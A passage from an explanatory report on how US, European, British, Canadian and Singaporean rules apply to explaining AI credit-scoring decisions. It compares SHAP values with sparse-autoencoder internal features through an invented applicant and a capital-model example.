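For a few years, lenders also had guidance written specifically for complex models. The CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022 and another on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons in 2023. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), stated that lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the real reasons for a refusal. A law firm's summary, *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, gives the example of an AI model that refuses someone because of their profession, where "insufficient projected income" is probably not specific enough.

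The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in all. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought said that the agency would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". In early December 2026, the CFPB's *Recent updates* listed no replacement guidance on refusal notices.

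The withdrawal removed an official explanation of how the rules apply to AI, but the regulation and its commentary remain in place and still prohibit lenders from giving vague reasons for a refusal. Enforcement may be weaker, because Vought also announced that the CFPB was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. He pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, the banking regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

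In 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. PYMNTS dates the final rule to 22 April, while Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) gives 1 May and reports that the rule would take effect in July. The rule covers the discouragement of applicants, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover unintended disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged.

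The duty to give reasons survived, as the commentary on the CFPB's website still contained all the requirements described above on 24 August 2026, after the reported start date. A lender whose network treats gambling payments as a sign of risk might unintentionally refuse one ethnic group more often. Even if ECOA no longer covers that effect, the lender must still tell a refused applicant if gambling payments were a principal reason.

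### Two notices for one applicant

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.85. It would then refuse the invented applicant whose bank transactions produced a score of 1.625. The lender chooses applicants who only just passed as the reference population, and their average score is 0.8. The notice therefore has to account for the gap of 0.825 between the applicant's score and that average.

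The applicant has "overdrawn after payday" at strength 2 and "gambling merchants" at strength 1, compared with averages of 1.5 and 0.1 among applicants who just passed. As before, this comparison attributes 0.25 to overdrafts and 0.45 to gambling. The remaining 0.125 is unexplained if what the SAE misses averages zero across the reference population.

To calculate SHAP values for the same network, the lender groups the applicant's 400 payments by type. When it leaves a group out, it substitutes payments of that type from applicants who narrowly passed. Suppose the network responds only to overdraft fees that closely follow a salary, so neither the fees nor the salary dates change the average score on their own. SHAP then splits their combined effect equally between the two groups.

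| From SHAP values | Share of gap | From internal features | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to gambling merchants | 0.513 | Gambling merchants | 0.45 |
| Overdraft fees | 0.156 | Overdrawn after payday | 0.25 |
| Salary payments | 0.156 | Unexplained | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.825 | Total | 0.825 |

The SHAP shares are slightly larger for each concept because, in this small network, the unexplained part is only more of the same two concepts, and SHAP leaves nothing out. A notice drawn from the SHAP values might read:

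> We have refused your application for a credit card. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Payments to gambling merchants
> 2. Overdraft fees
> 3. Salary payments

And a notice drawn from the internal features:

> We have refused your application for a credit card. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Gambling merchants
> 2. Overdrawn after payday

Both notices would also need the standard ECOA paragraph on discrimination. Comparing the applicant with all applicants could rank overdrafts above gambling. The commentary allows either comparison group, so a lender that stated only one reason could pick gambling or overdrafts by its choice of group. Listing both reasons avoids the problem here.

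### Whether the network "actually scored" a feature

The gambling payments, overdraft fees and salary payments on the SHAP notice raise no problem on this point, because the network received records of all three and those records changed its output. The lender chose how to group these records, but lenders already merge related input variables into one reason.

The internal feature "gambling merchants" is harder to classify. The CFPB does not define "factor" in this commentary, and the question appears to be untested. The argument for including the feature is that ablating it lowers the score by 0.5. A factor also does not have to be raw data. For example, card utilisation is calculated from a balance and a limit, and it is clearly something a scorecard scores.

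But a lender calculates utilisation before scoring, using a formula anyone can repeat, whereas an analyst found the "gambling merchants" feature afterwards, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the scoring model's activations. An SAE trained from a different random seed might have produced "online casinos" and "sports betting" instead. It would be odd if the factors "actually scored" depended on a seed chosen after the scoring model was built.

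I find the objection persuasive against citing the feature itself, but not against using it to find the reason. The eleven payments to betting sites were in the applicant's record and the network processed them, so a notice that reads "payments to betting sites" names data that the model used, whichever SAE the analyst trained. The lender has used the feature to select the reason, and the commentary gives lenders some freedom in how they do that.

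A lender that feeds internal features into a logistic regression is in a much stronger position, because it can plausibly claim that the system scored each feature. The features also stay the same until the lender replaces the sparse autoencoder, and it would have to treat that replacement as a change to the credit model.

### Checking the labels and the facts

The commentary requires the stated reasons to be accurate as well as relevant, so a notice that relies on a false label for a feature is false even if the calculation behind it is correct. A label that is right on average may still be wrong for the applicant who receives the notice, so the lender should test it on that applicant's own file.

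To test the label "gambling merchants", the lender can replace the eleven betting payments with payments to other shops, keeping the amounts and times the same. If the label is right, the score should fall from 1.625 to about 1.06. If the score stays near 1.6, the feature may respond to late-night payments, and the label would be wrong. To test "overdrawn after payday", the lender can move the March and April fees to the middle of the month. If the score hardly changes, the timing did not matter, and "overdraft fees" is the accurate reason.

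The SHAP notice has a different problem. Most readers would take "salary payments" to mean that their salary was too low, and an applicant might send in proof of a pay rise, which would change nothing. The phrase does correctly identify data that affected the score, and the lender does not have to explain how. The withdrawn circular gives a similar example, in which a lender refuses someone because of their profession but gives insufficient income as the reason. Here, though, the misleading wording comes from the SHAP calculation. "Overdrawn after payday" is clearer because it names the combination that mattered. The lender could get the same result from SHAP by grouping salaries and fees together, but it would first have to suspect that they were connected.

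In the invented validation case, a feature labelled "discount supermarkets" actually tracked merchant names cut off after 12 characters. If that feature had caused a refusal, the lender would have had to give the format of the merchant names as the reason, because the commentary requires the actual reason even when its relevance is unclear. Sending that notice would have been embarrassing, but drafting it would have revealed the fault.

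The applicant's next step is to check the stated reasons against a bank statement. "Overdraft fees" and "payments to gambling merchants" match individual lines on the statement. "Overdrawn after payday" is harder to check because the applicant has to look for fees after each salary payment. A better reason would be "Overdraft fees within three days of your salary in March and April". The regulation does not require this detail, but it is easy to produce from the feature's strength at each position in the record.

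If the bank charged both fees by mistake, correcting the record would remove the whole overdraft effect and lower the score to about 0.56, well under the limit. If the betting payments were made with a stolen card, removing them would leave the score at about 1.06, and the applicant would still be refused. Yet both notices list gambling first, because people who narrowly passed have many overdrafts but little gambling. An applicant who checked only the top reason could miss the error that led to the refusal.

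An applicant's rights depend partly on where the lender got its records. Under the FCRA, a lender must disclose that it relied on information from a source other than the applicant or its own files. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental history, which gives a refused borrower different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. A bank that scores its own customers' accounts may therefore have fewer obligations to them than one that buys transaction data. In either case, there is no record of "overdrawn after payday, strength 2" to correct. The applicant can dispute a payment but has no comparable way to dispute the network's interpretation of it.

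Colorado will soon go further. From 1 January 2027, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct inaccuracies, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). For the invented applicant, "all the data" would include 400 payments. A list of internal features could help the applicant find the few payments that mattered, but it could hardly replace the full list of payments.

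### A principal reason in the remainder

The notice from internal features leaves an unexplained remainder of 0.125, half as large as the overdraft reason. This is 8% of the total score but 15% of the gap, because comparison with other applicants shrinks the named contributions but doesn't change the remainder.

The remainder is harmless in this example, but in a full-size network a small remainder could contain several large hidden concepts that partly cancel out. Suppose late rent adds 0.40 to the gap and regular saving subtracts 0.275, leaving the same remainder of 0.125. Late rent would then be the second most important reason, ahead of overdrafts, and the notice would unlawfully omit it.

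The lender can look for such a reason without an SAE, using a check similar to the one FinRegLab recommends for reasons left off a SHAP notice. The lender replaces the applicant's rent payments with those of applicants who narrowly passed. If this lowers the score by 0.40, late rent belongs on the list.

SHAP values leave no unexplained remainder, but a group called "other payments" could hide the same kind of cancellation. The lender can split that group and recalculate, down to single payments if necessary, but an analyst has no list of parts into which to split an SAE's reconstruction error. With the language-model recipe of Zhuo and colleagues, error terms accounted for more than a third of the influence on the output, so for a comparable credit model I would not send a notice based on internal features alone.

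### Payments and words too small to be reasons

The case for internal features is strongest when a model's individual inputs are too small to serve as reasons. If a gap of 0.825 is divided among 400 payments, each payment accounts for about 0.002, so a list of the top four would explain almost none of the gap.

Merchant category codes can sort the payments into some usable groups, but they don't capture patterns over time, such as wages that arrive a little later each month or a customer who borrows from one lender to repay another. If the network responds to such a pattern, SHAP values for the usual categories will split its effect among salaries, transfers and loan payments. A single internal feature might represent the whole pattern. The lender could then define the pattern using ordinary data, test whether removing it from the record improves the score, and describe it in words the applicant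 can check.

The case for internal features is even stronger when the model reads text. A language model that scores a business loan application might respond to the firm's dependence on one customer for most of its sales. SHAP values for separate words might highlight "contract", "annual" and "sole", none of which is a reason for refusal. A feature for dependence on one customer could lead the analyst to the relevant sentence, and the analyst could then delete that sentence to test its effect. The commentary allows lenders to tell some business applicants of a decision orally, but lenders can also choose to follow the consumer rules for all business applicants.

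If the language model only drafts a memo and an officer decides, the reasons given under ECOA must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. An account of the model's internal features would not supply those reasons. The greater danger is that the memo contains an invented late payment, the officer repeats it, and the notice then cites a factor that was never in the record.

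Lenders don't have to use a model whose inputs are so hard to explain. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't reliably identify the principal reasons for a refusal should use a simpler model. Internal features would be worth using if they let lenders keep the better predictions of a transaction model and still send accurate notices.

### What readers do with an explanation

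Even an accurate notice may not help someone spot a mistake. The most relevant experiment is *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and written by its staff and two academics. In it, 8,860 UK adults recruited online each reviewed five invented credit applications. For each application, they saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and they earned money for correctly accepting or challenging the decision.

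The decisions came from a simple decision tree that the researchers had built on real credit files. Two decisions were right, and three were wrongful refusals. The algorithm based one refusal on a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. It based another only on debt collection, without taking into account an income of £180,000 and low credit use. The last refusal did not take into account an income of £280,000.

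The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The control group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the input variables the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The other two groups saw a combination of the two, one with the exact decision rule and one without. The table gives the control group's accuracy and the other groups' differences from it in percentage points.

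| Decision | Data overview | Important variables | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one variable | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant variable ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Explanations of how the algorithm worked helped people slightly when the data was wrong but made them worse at challenging bad reasoning. The control group accepted the correct refusal about as often as the others did, so it was not simply more suspicious. People who saw more of the algorithm's reasoning were also more confident, even though they did worse. In those groups, 76–78% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% in the control group.

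Belton and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. A wrong entry may be easier to spot when there is less to read. People who learn the algorithm's reasoning may also check only whether the algorithm followed it, not whether it was sound. The paper cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which more information also made a model's mistakes harder to detect.

A US notice most resembles the list of important variables, although it is shorter and omits their importance and direction. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the CFPB's view that a few reasons are enough if the aim is to catch wrong data. It also suggests a limit to Colorado's approach, because participants were worse at catching wrong data with the overview of all the data, and Colorado wants people to correct such errors. The difference was small, though, and participants had the correct details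 in front of them. Someone with 400 payments to check might do much worse.

The study is also limited because its participants judged invented applicants, had no loan of their own at stake, and were counted as correct when they agreed with the researchers' prediction of missed payments. Other experiments measured opinions more than performance. In a study of 160 people by Dodge and colleagues, the type of explanation affected how fair a decision seemed, while Binns and colleagues (2018) found that the situation affected people's sense of justice more than the style of explanation did. Neither result shows whether readers could find an error.

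Familiar wording does not guarantee understanding either. In a later FCA experiment on the cost of loans, participants understood the annual percentage rate poorly but still used it to decide which loan was cheaper. The phrase "gambling merchants" is equally familiar, and an applicant who has placed a few bets may accept it without wondering whether the model responded to something else.

None of these experiments used internal features. A lender could test explanations based on them by giving volunteers real, anonymised transaction records and one of three notices: the SHAP version, the version with feature labels, or the labels together with the dates of the relevant payments. Some records would contain a false payment, and some notices would contain a false label. The lender could then measure how many of these errors the volunteers caught and how often they challenged a correct notice.

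## Validation rules in Europe, Britain, Canada and Singapore

Banks need a supervisor's approval before using some models, mainly capital models, which estimate how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses. After reading a report on such a model's internal features, the supervisor can reject the model, ask for more evidence or attach conditions, so the report matters more than it would under the non-binding US guidance.

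### Why capital models need approval

By default, a bank calculates its capital with fixed percentages for each type of loan. With permission, it may use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach and estimate the risk itself. For credit card balances, the international formula for the capital required per euro lent is

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the balance lost in a default, R is a correlation fixed at 0.04, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, minus the loss in an average year.

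A bank with €1 billion in card balances, an LGD of 75% and a true PD of 3% needs €51.6 million in capital. If its network estimates the PD at 2%, the formula gives €38.6 million, a quarter less. No customer would complain, and the bank would have no financial reason to look for the error. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall that in 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, warned that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well would give no confidence in the bank's ratings.

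### The European Central Bank's guide

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides on these applications for the banks it supervises. It added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The current edition from June, ECB (2026), only removed material on an unrelated parameter. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* confirms that the expectations on explainability remain.

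The ECB presents the guide as its understanding of the EU's capital rules. The guide is not law and cannot go beyond those rules, and a bank may depart from anything labelled "best practice" if it complies with them in another way. But a bank that departs from the guide has to persuade the ECB, which also decides on the bank's application.

The ECB defines machine learning as complex models with many parameters, highly non-linear behaviour and limited explainability, and it excludes logistic regression. A lender that fed a network's internal features into a logistic regression could therefore say that the regression was not machine learning, but the network still would be. The ECB generally treats a bank's first switch from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which requires the bank to apply for approval.

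According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the new section is meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable. For validation, the ECB expects banks to rely on "a set of explainability techniques and tools" for three jobs:

- finding the circumstances, including single cases, in which the model does not work well
- finding the causes when its performance or stability gets worse
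- finding the reasons why its estimates differ from what later happened

US guidance lets a bank choose between interpretability measures and benchmarking, but the ECB expects banks to use explanation tools as standard practice. It also expects them to use more than one, so a bank could add explanations based on internal features while still using SHAP.

Internal features suit the third job best. In the invented validation case, the validator used a feature for shortened merchant names to find out why predicted defaults exceeded actual ones. However, the ECB also wants banks to explore the data for a machine-learning model, including its formats and possible sources of bias, before using it. A bank that did this properly might have found the shortened names without an SAE.

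The ECB's next expectation is harder to meet. Validators should examine the explanation tools themselves at least once a year and judge whether they are adequate and appropriate. An SAE therefore needs a review under the ECB's guide even if it doesn't count as a model, whereas in the United States a bank can argue that an SAE isn't a model that needs validating. A sensible review would measure the SAE's reconstruction error on recent borrowers, retest the labels of the features cited during the year, and check whether a second SAE finds the same features. SHAP also needs a yearly review, but the questions are more familiar, such as whether the reference population is still suitable.

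The ECB says validators should also assess how far a credit model's results depend on its settings and on randomness in training. A supervisor could fairly ask the same about an SAE. The bank also needs people who can answer such questions, because the ECB expects developers, validators, auditors, model users and senior management to know enough about machine learning to do their jobs.

### What banks told the European Banking Authority

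The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for the EU's capital rules, asked banks about machine learning in a November 2021 discussion paper. It published the results in August 2023 in *Machine learning for IRB models*. The report, which is not binding, repeats recommendations from the discussion paper.

Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models* reproduces the EBA's figures on how banks make such models explainable. Shapley values account for 40%, documentation for 28%, graphical tools for 20% and sensitivity analysis for 8%. Deloitte calls these shares of respondents, but 40% of the 14 respondents would be 5.6. The percentages match 10, 7, 5 and 2 out of 25 answers, with one left over, so some respondents probably gave more than one answer. If no respondent named the same measure twice, 10 of the 14 used Shapley values.

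SHAP is therefore the usual tool in a very small group. The list omits internal features, but banks answered before researchers had applied SAEs to large language models, so we can't infer from this how supervisors would receive internal features.

The written answers explain why the group was small. The French banking federation (FBF) reported in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning for capital, partly because of problems with interpretability and partly because they did not know what the regulator would accept. The ECB's new section partly addresses the second concern, and the ECB says it wrote the section because the industry had asked for clarification.

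Other banks had gone further in using machine learning. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, an industry answer published by the EBA, mentions a machine-learning component that reads the text of annual reports to help rate large companies. Internal features would be most useful for a component like this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

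### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The British, Canadian and Singaporean texts are also supervisory expectations rather than laws, but they cover more than capital models. Only the British one was in effect in December 2026.

| Text | Applies to | Takes effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23 (Britain) | Banks with approved capital models | 17 May 2024 | In effect, extended in April 2026 |
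| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Banks, insurers, trust and loan companies | 1 May 2027 | Final, not yet in effect |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Final, not yet in effect |

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *SS1/23* in 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA describes explainability as how far a person can understand a model's workings "in non-technical terms". It also considers a model more complex if it lacks explainability, and expects model users to know the model's merits and limits.

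An internal-feature report could do well on the first point, because "overdrawn after payday" is a non-technical term. But the PRA's description concerns how the model works, and a familiar label may describe that incorrectly. A bank that gives its board a page of plain labels should also include the test result for each label and the share of the score that the features don't explain.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as having "enforcement bite" and lists no new PRA rules specific to AI. In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI under SS1/23 with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it regulates, and explainability was on the agenda, according to a text reproduced by RegAlert.

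The main change since then concerns stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that since April 2026 the PRA has assessed the stress-test models of banks with approved capital models against SS1/23. An explanation is more useful for these models because validators cannot compare the forecast with an outcome unless the recession happens. The explanation is also harder to trust, because an SAE trained on data from good years may have no features for what matters in a bad one.

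Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025. The guideline is principles-based and bans no type of model, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, so a Canadian bank may use a transaction network if it manages the risk. In the 2023 draft, OSFI expected validators to ensure that a model was "understandable to relevant stakeholders", in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paraphrase. Firms asked for more detail, so OSFI added guidance on explainability for each stage of a model's life.

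The needs of "relevant stakeholders" are hard to meet with explanations from internal features, because the same report has to work for different people. In a paper with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI suggested that the right level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters and how complex the model is. A validator could use an attribution graph with 55 nodes, but a branch manager would need two or three sentences drawn from it, and somebody would have to check that those sentences were still true.

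The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, including the generative models that the US agencies left out of their guidance. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS calls its approach "principles-based and risk-proportionate". According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, MAS intended the guidelines, as drafted in November 2025, to complement its existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise those principles, firms that use AI should let customers ask about, appeal against and request reviews of decisions that affect them.

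Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the parts of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027. The parts on controls over a model's life cycle and on staff skills and capacity take effect in October 2028. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2024 MAS saw a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. A bank that tested explanations from a language model's internal features before October 2028 would be working on a gap that MAS had already identified.

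### The BIS proposal to trade explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues published *Managing explanations* in September 2025 through the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that helps supervisors apply international standards. The paper gives their own views and is not binding. They argue that current rules are hard to apply to complex AI and that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that nobody can fully explain.

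They define explainability as the extent to which a person can explain a model's output, for example why it recommended a refusal. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the recommendation. By these definitions, SHAP provides explainability, and internal features are an attempt at interpretability. The terms are not settled, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the US standards institute NIST uses them nearly the other way round.

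The paper lists five limits of existing tools such as SHAP and LIME. An explanation may be unfaithful, may change greatly after a small change in the data, and may hold in one dataset but fail in a broader population. A misleading explanation may also look plausible, and there is no accepted measure of correctness.

Internal features have all of these limits. They may do better on the second, instability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research in which methods that alter the inputs were less stable than methods based on gradients, and analysts often use gradients to calculate a feature's contribution. But training a new SAE can change the features themselves, a source of instability that SHAP does not have. Internal features may be worse on the last limit, because a well-chosen label makes an explanation more convincing whether or not the explanation is true.

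Supervisors want the strictest checks on the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. Rules for third-party models vary widely. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. On a strict reading of the Emirati rule, a report that left a third of a model's computation unexplained would count against the bank.

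According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, strict rules effectively prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of tools that might manage risk better. Under the proposed solution, the explanation required would depend on the model's complexity and how critical its use is. An internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that affects customers. For critical uses, supervisors could accept limited explainability if the model performs clearly better and the bank assesses the risks properly and adds safeguards.

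For capital models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' abstract lists as safeguards either limits on the risk categories and loans for which a bank may use complex AI, or an output floor, which stops a model from reducing capital below a set share of the standard calculation. The standard calculation gives about €60 million for the €1 billion of card balances, using the usual 75% risk weight for retail loans and an 8% capital ratio. The table applies two possible floors to this portfolio alone. The lower floor is 72.5%, which international rules already apply to a bank's models as a whole, and the higher one is invented.

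| Floor | Capital held if the network estimates a PD of 2% | Shortfall if the true PD is 3% | Saving compared with the standard calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €38.6 million | €13.0 million | €21.4 million |
| 72.5% | €43.5 million | €8.1 million | €16.5 million |
| 90% | €54.0 million | None | €6.0 million |

A floor works even if nobody understands the network. But a floor high enough to cover this error also removes most of the reward for a better model when the network is right. It also doesn't help borrowers whose risk the network misjudges, so it cannot replace an explanation when the same model decides who gets a loan. This could happen in the EU, where banks must use their approved ratings in lending as well as for capital. The ECB expects that if the EU's AI Act affects capital models, it will do so through this link.

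Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also report more concrete safeguards from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). An insurer could use complex AI only to challenge or fine-tune a traditional model, or use it with "explainability tools such as Shapley values or LIME". If the tools are not good enough for a high-risk use, the insurer could consider a simpler model. It could instead rely on better data management and human oversight, and have the system fail safely or pass unusual cases to a person. The IAIS recognises the limits of Shapley values, but naming them gives SHAP a standing with supervisors that internal features lack.

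I think the proposal to trade explanation for performance is weakest on performance. A capital model has to be right in a severe recession, and few banks have data on more than one or two. A network may clearly outperform a scorecard in ordinary years for reasons that no longer hold in a crisis. Supervisors would then have given up explanation in exchange for a benefit they could not check, and they would be less likely to notice the problem in advance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly address this by asking supervisors to train staff who can evaluate AI models.

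Their survey of the rules was also soon out of date. They left out the ECB's guide because they regarded it as a restatement of international standards, but the ECB had added a section on machine learning to it six weeks earlier. They write that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, a question the ECB had just addressed. Three days after their paper came out, OSFI replaced the Canadian draft they discuss.

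The paper mentions mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes SAEs and circuit tracing, only in passing. A footnote cites a classification of techniques for explaining generative AI into "feature-based, sample-based, mechanistic and probing-based", but does not discuss the mechanistic kind. The ECB's expectations for validators do not name any technique. OSFI's summaries of E-23 and the published accounts of the Singapore guidelines do not mention mechanistic interpretability either. A bank that submitted an internal-feature report would therefore have to explain the method to its supervisor before discussing the findings.

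### How the model works, and whether others can check

Internal features have a clear advantage over SHAP when a supervisor asks how a model reached its result, because SHAP can show which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing OSFI's draft, describe explaining how a model reached its result as an overarching requirement.

Suppose a network rates a company partly on the text of its annual report. One page says the parent company guarantees its debts, but a note forty pages later says the guarantee ends in March. SHAP values might highlight words on both pages. An attribution graph might show features for "parent guarantee" and "ends soon" feeding a later feature for "loss of support", which raises the predicted risk. The validator could then change March to a date ten years away and check whether the later feature weakens and the predicted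 risk falls. The graph would still be incomplete, and its advantage over SHAP values disappears for boosted trees.

Explanations from internal features are harder for someone outside the bank to reproduce than SHAP values. The ECB expects documentation that would let a qualified third party understand a model independently and replicate its development. That expectation concerns the credit model, but a supervisor who relies on an explanation will want to check it in the same way. An outsider who has the model, the data, the reference population and the software settings can recalculate the SHAP values.

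An outsider who trains a new SAE may not find the same features. If a report cited three random features, all three would be stable about 53% of the time with the most reproducible design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested on GPT-2, and 14% of the time with TopK. The chance for a real report is probably higher, because the features that matter most tend to be stable.

If the bank provides its own SAE, the outsider can reproduce the calculations but cannot tell whether another SAE would have produced different reasons.

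## The EU AI Act's duties for credit scoring

A bank can sometimes persuade its supervisor to accept a departure from a supervisory guide, but it must obey the EU's AI Act. The Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires explanations for supervisors, loan officers and applicants. In July 2026, the Parliament and Council amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed most of the duties that matter to lenders.

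### Which credit models are high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives two reasons for including them. Scores determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and they may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The Finnish score of 2015, which penalised applicants for their sex and mother tongue, is an example of such discrimination.

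The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear that a bank cannot avoid high-risk classification by having a loan officer approve each decision, because classification depends on what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people. A network that predicts from a person's payments whether they will repay is profiling them.

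The exemption could matter more for language models that draft loan memos. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, which is exempt if the official must review the relevant information before deciding. A system that only summarises a loan file might qualify by analogy, but one that recommends refusal probably would not. The Commission also treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. On that reading, a European bank that copied Nubank's design could not claim the exemption for the transformer just because a second network produces the final score.

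Point 5(b) does not cover loans to companies. The Commission's draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons even when they trade, but in one example it puts the credit score of an owner whose business is not a legal entity outside point 5(b) if the system uses only business data. A bank that scores a shopkeeper from an account used for both business and household spending should assume that point 5(b) applies. According to the Commission's examples, point 5(b) also excludes systems that only monitor existing loans, value collateral or handle complaints about refusals.

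The fraud exception takes many of the neural networks whose internal features researchers could study out of the high-risk category. Annex III excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", and the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used neural networks mainly for that. The recital mentions only fraud systems "provided for by Union law", but a recital cannot override the text it explains. If a bank feeds a fraud score into its credit score, the Commission's approach to connected components would probably make both systems high-risk. The recital also excludes systems that calculate capital requirements, but using the same rating to decide on consumer loans is a second purpose, which is high-risk.

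### One bank in two roles

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use, so a bank that trains its own credit network is both provider and deployer. The bank's model developers then owe its lending staff the duties that a vendor would owe a customer. These duties still matter within a bank, because loan officers may know as little about the network as an outside customer would.

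A bank that buys a finished scoring system is normally only its deployer. If the bank uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, it changes the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The Act lets banks reuse some of their existing governance. A bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically satisfies most of the provider's duty to run a quality management system. It must still have a risk management system, a plan for monitoring the model after launch and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. It can keep the technical documentation and logs among the records that financial law already requires. Following the governance rules also fulfills its duty as a deployer to monitor the system.

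These shortcuts affect where a bank files its documentation, but not what the documentation or an explanation must contain. They also do not apply to the bank's duties towards loan officers and applicants. A validation report that satisfied the ECB would be useful evidence, but the bank would still have to show that its loan officers can interpret the score.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

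The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. For systems listed in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
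| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Supervising authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Output that users can interpret (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Deployer's overseers | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect until December 2027 |
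| Information on a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Model's provider | Provider building on it | 2 August 2025 |

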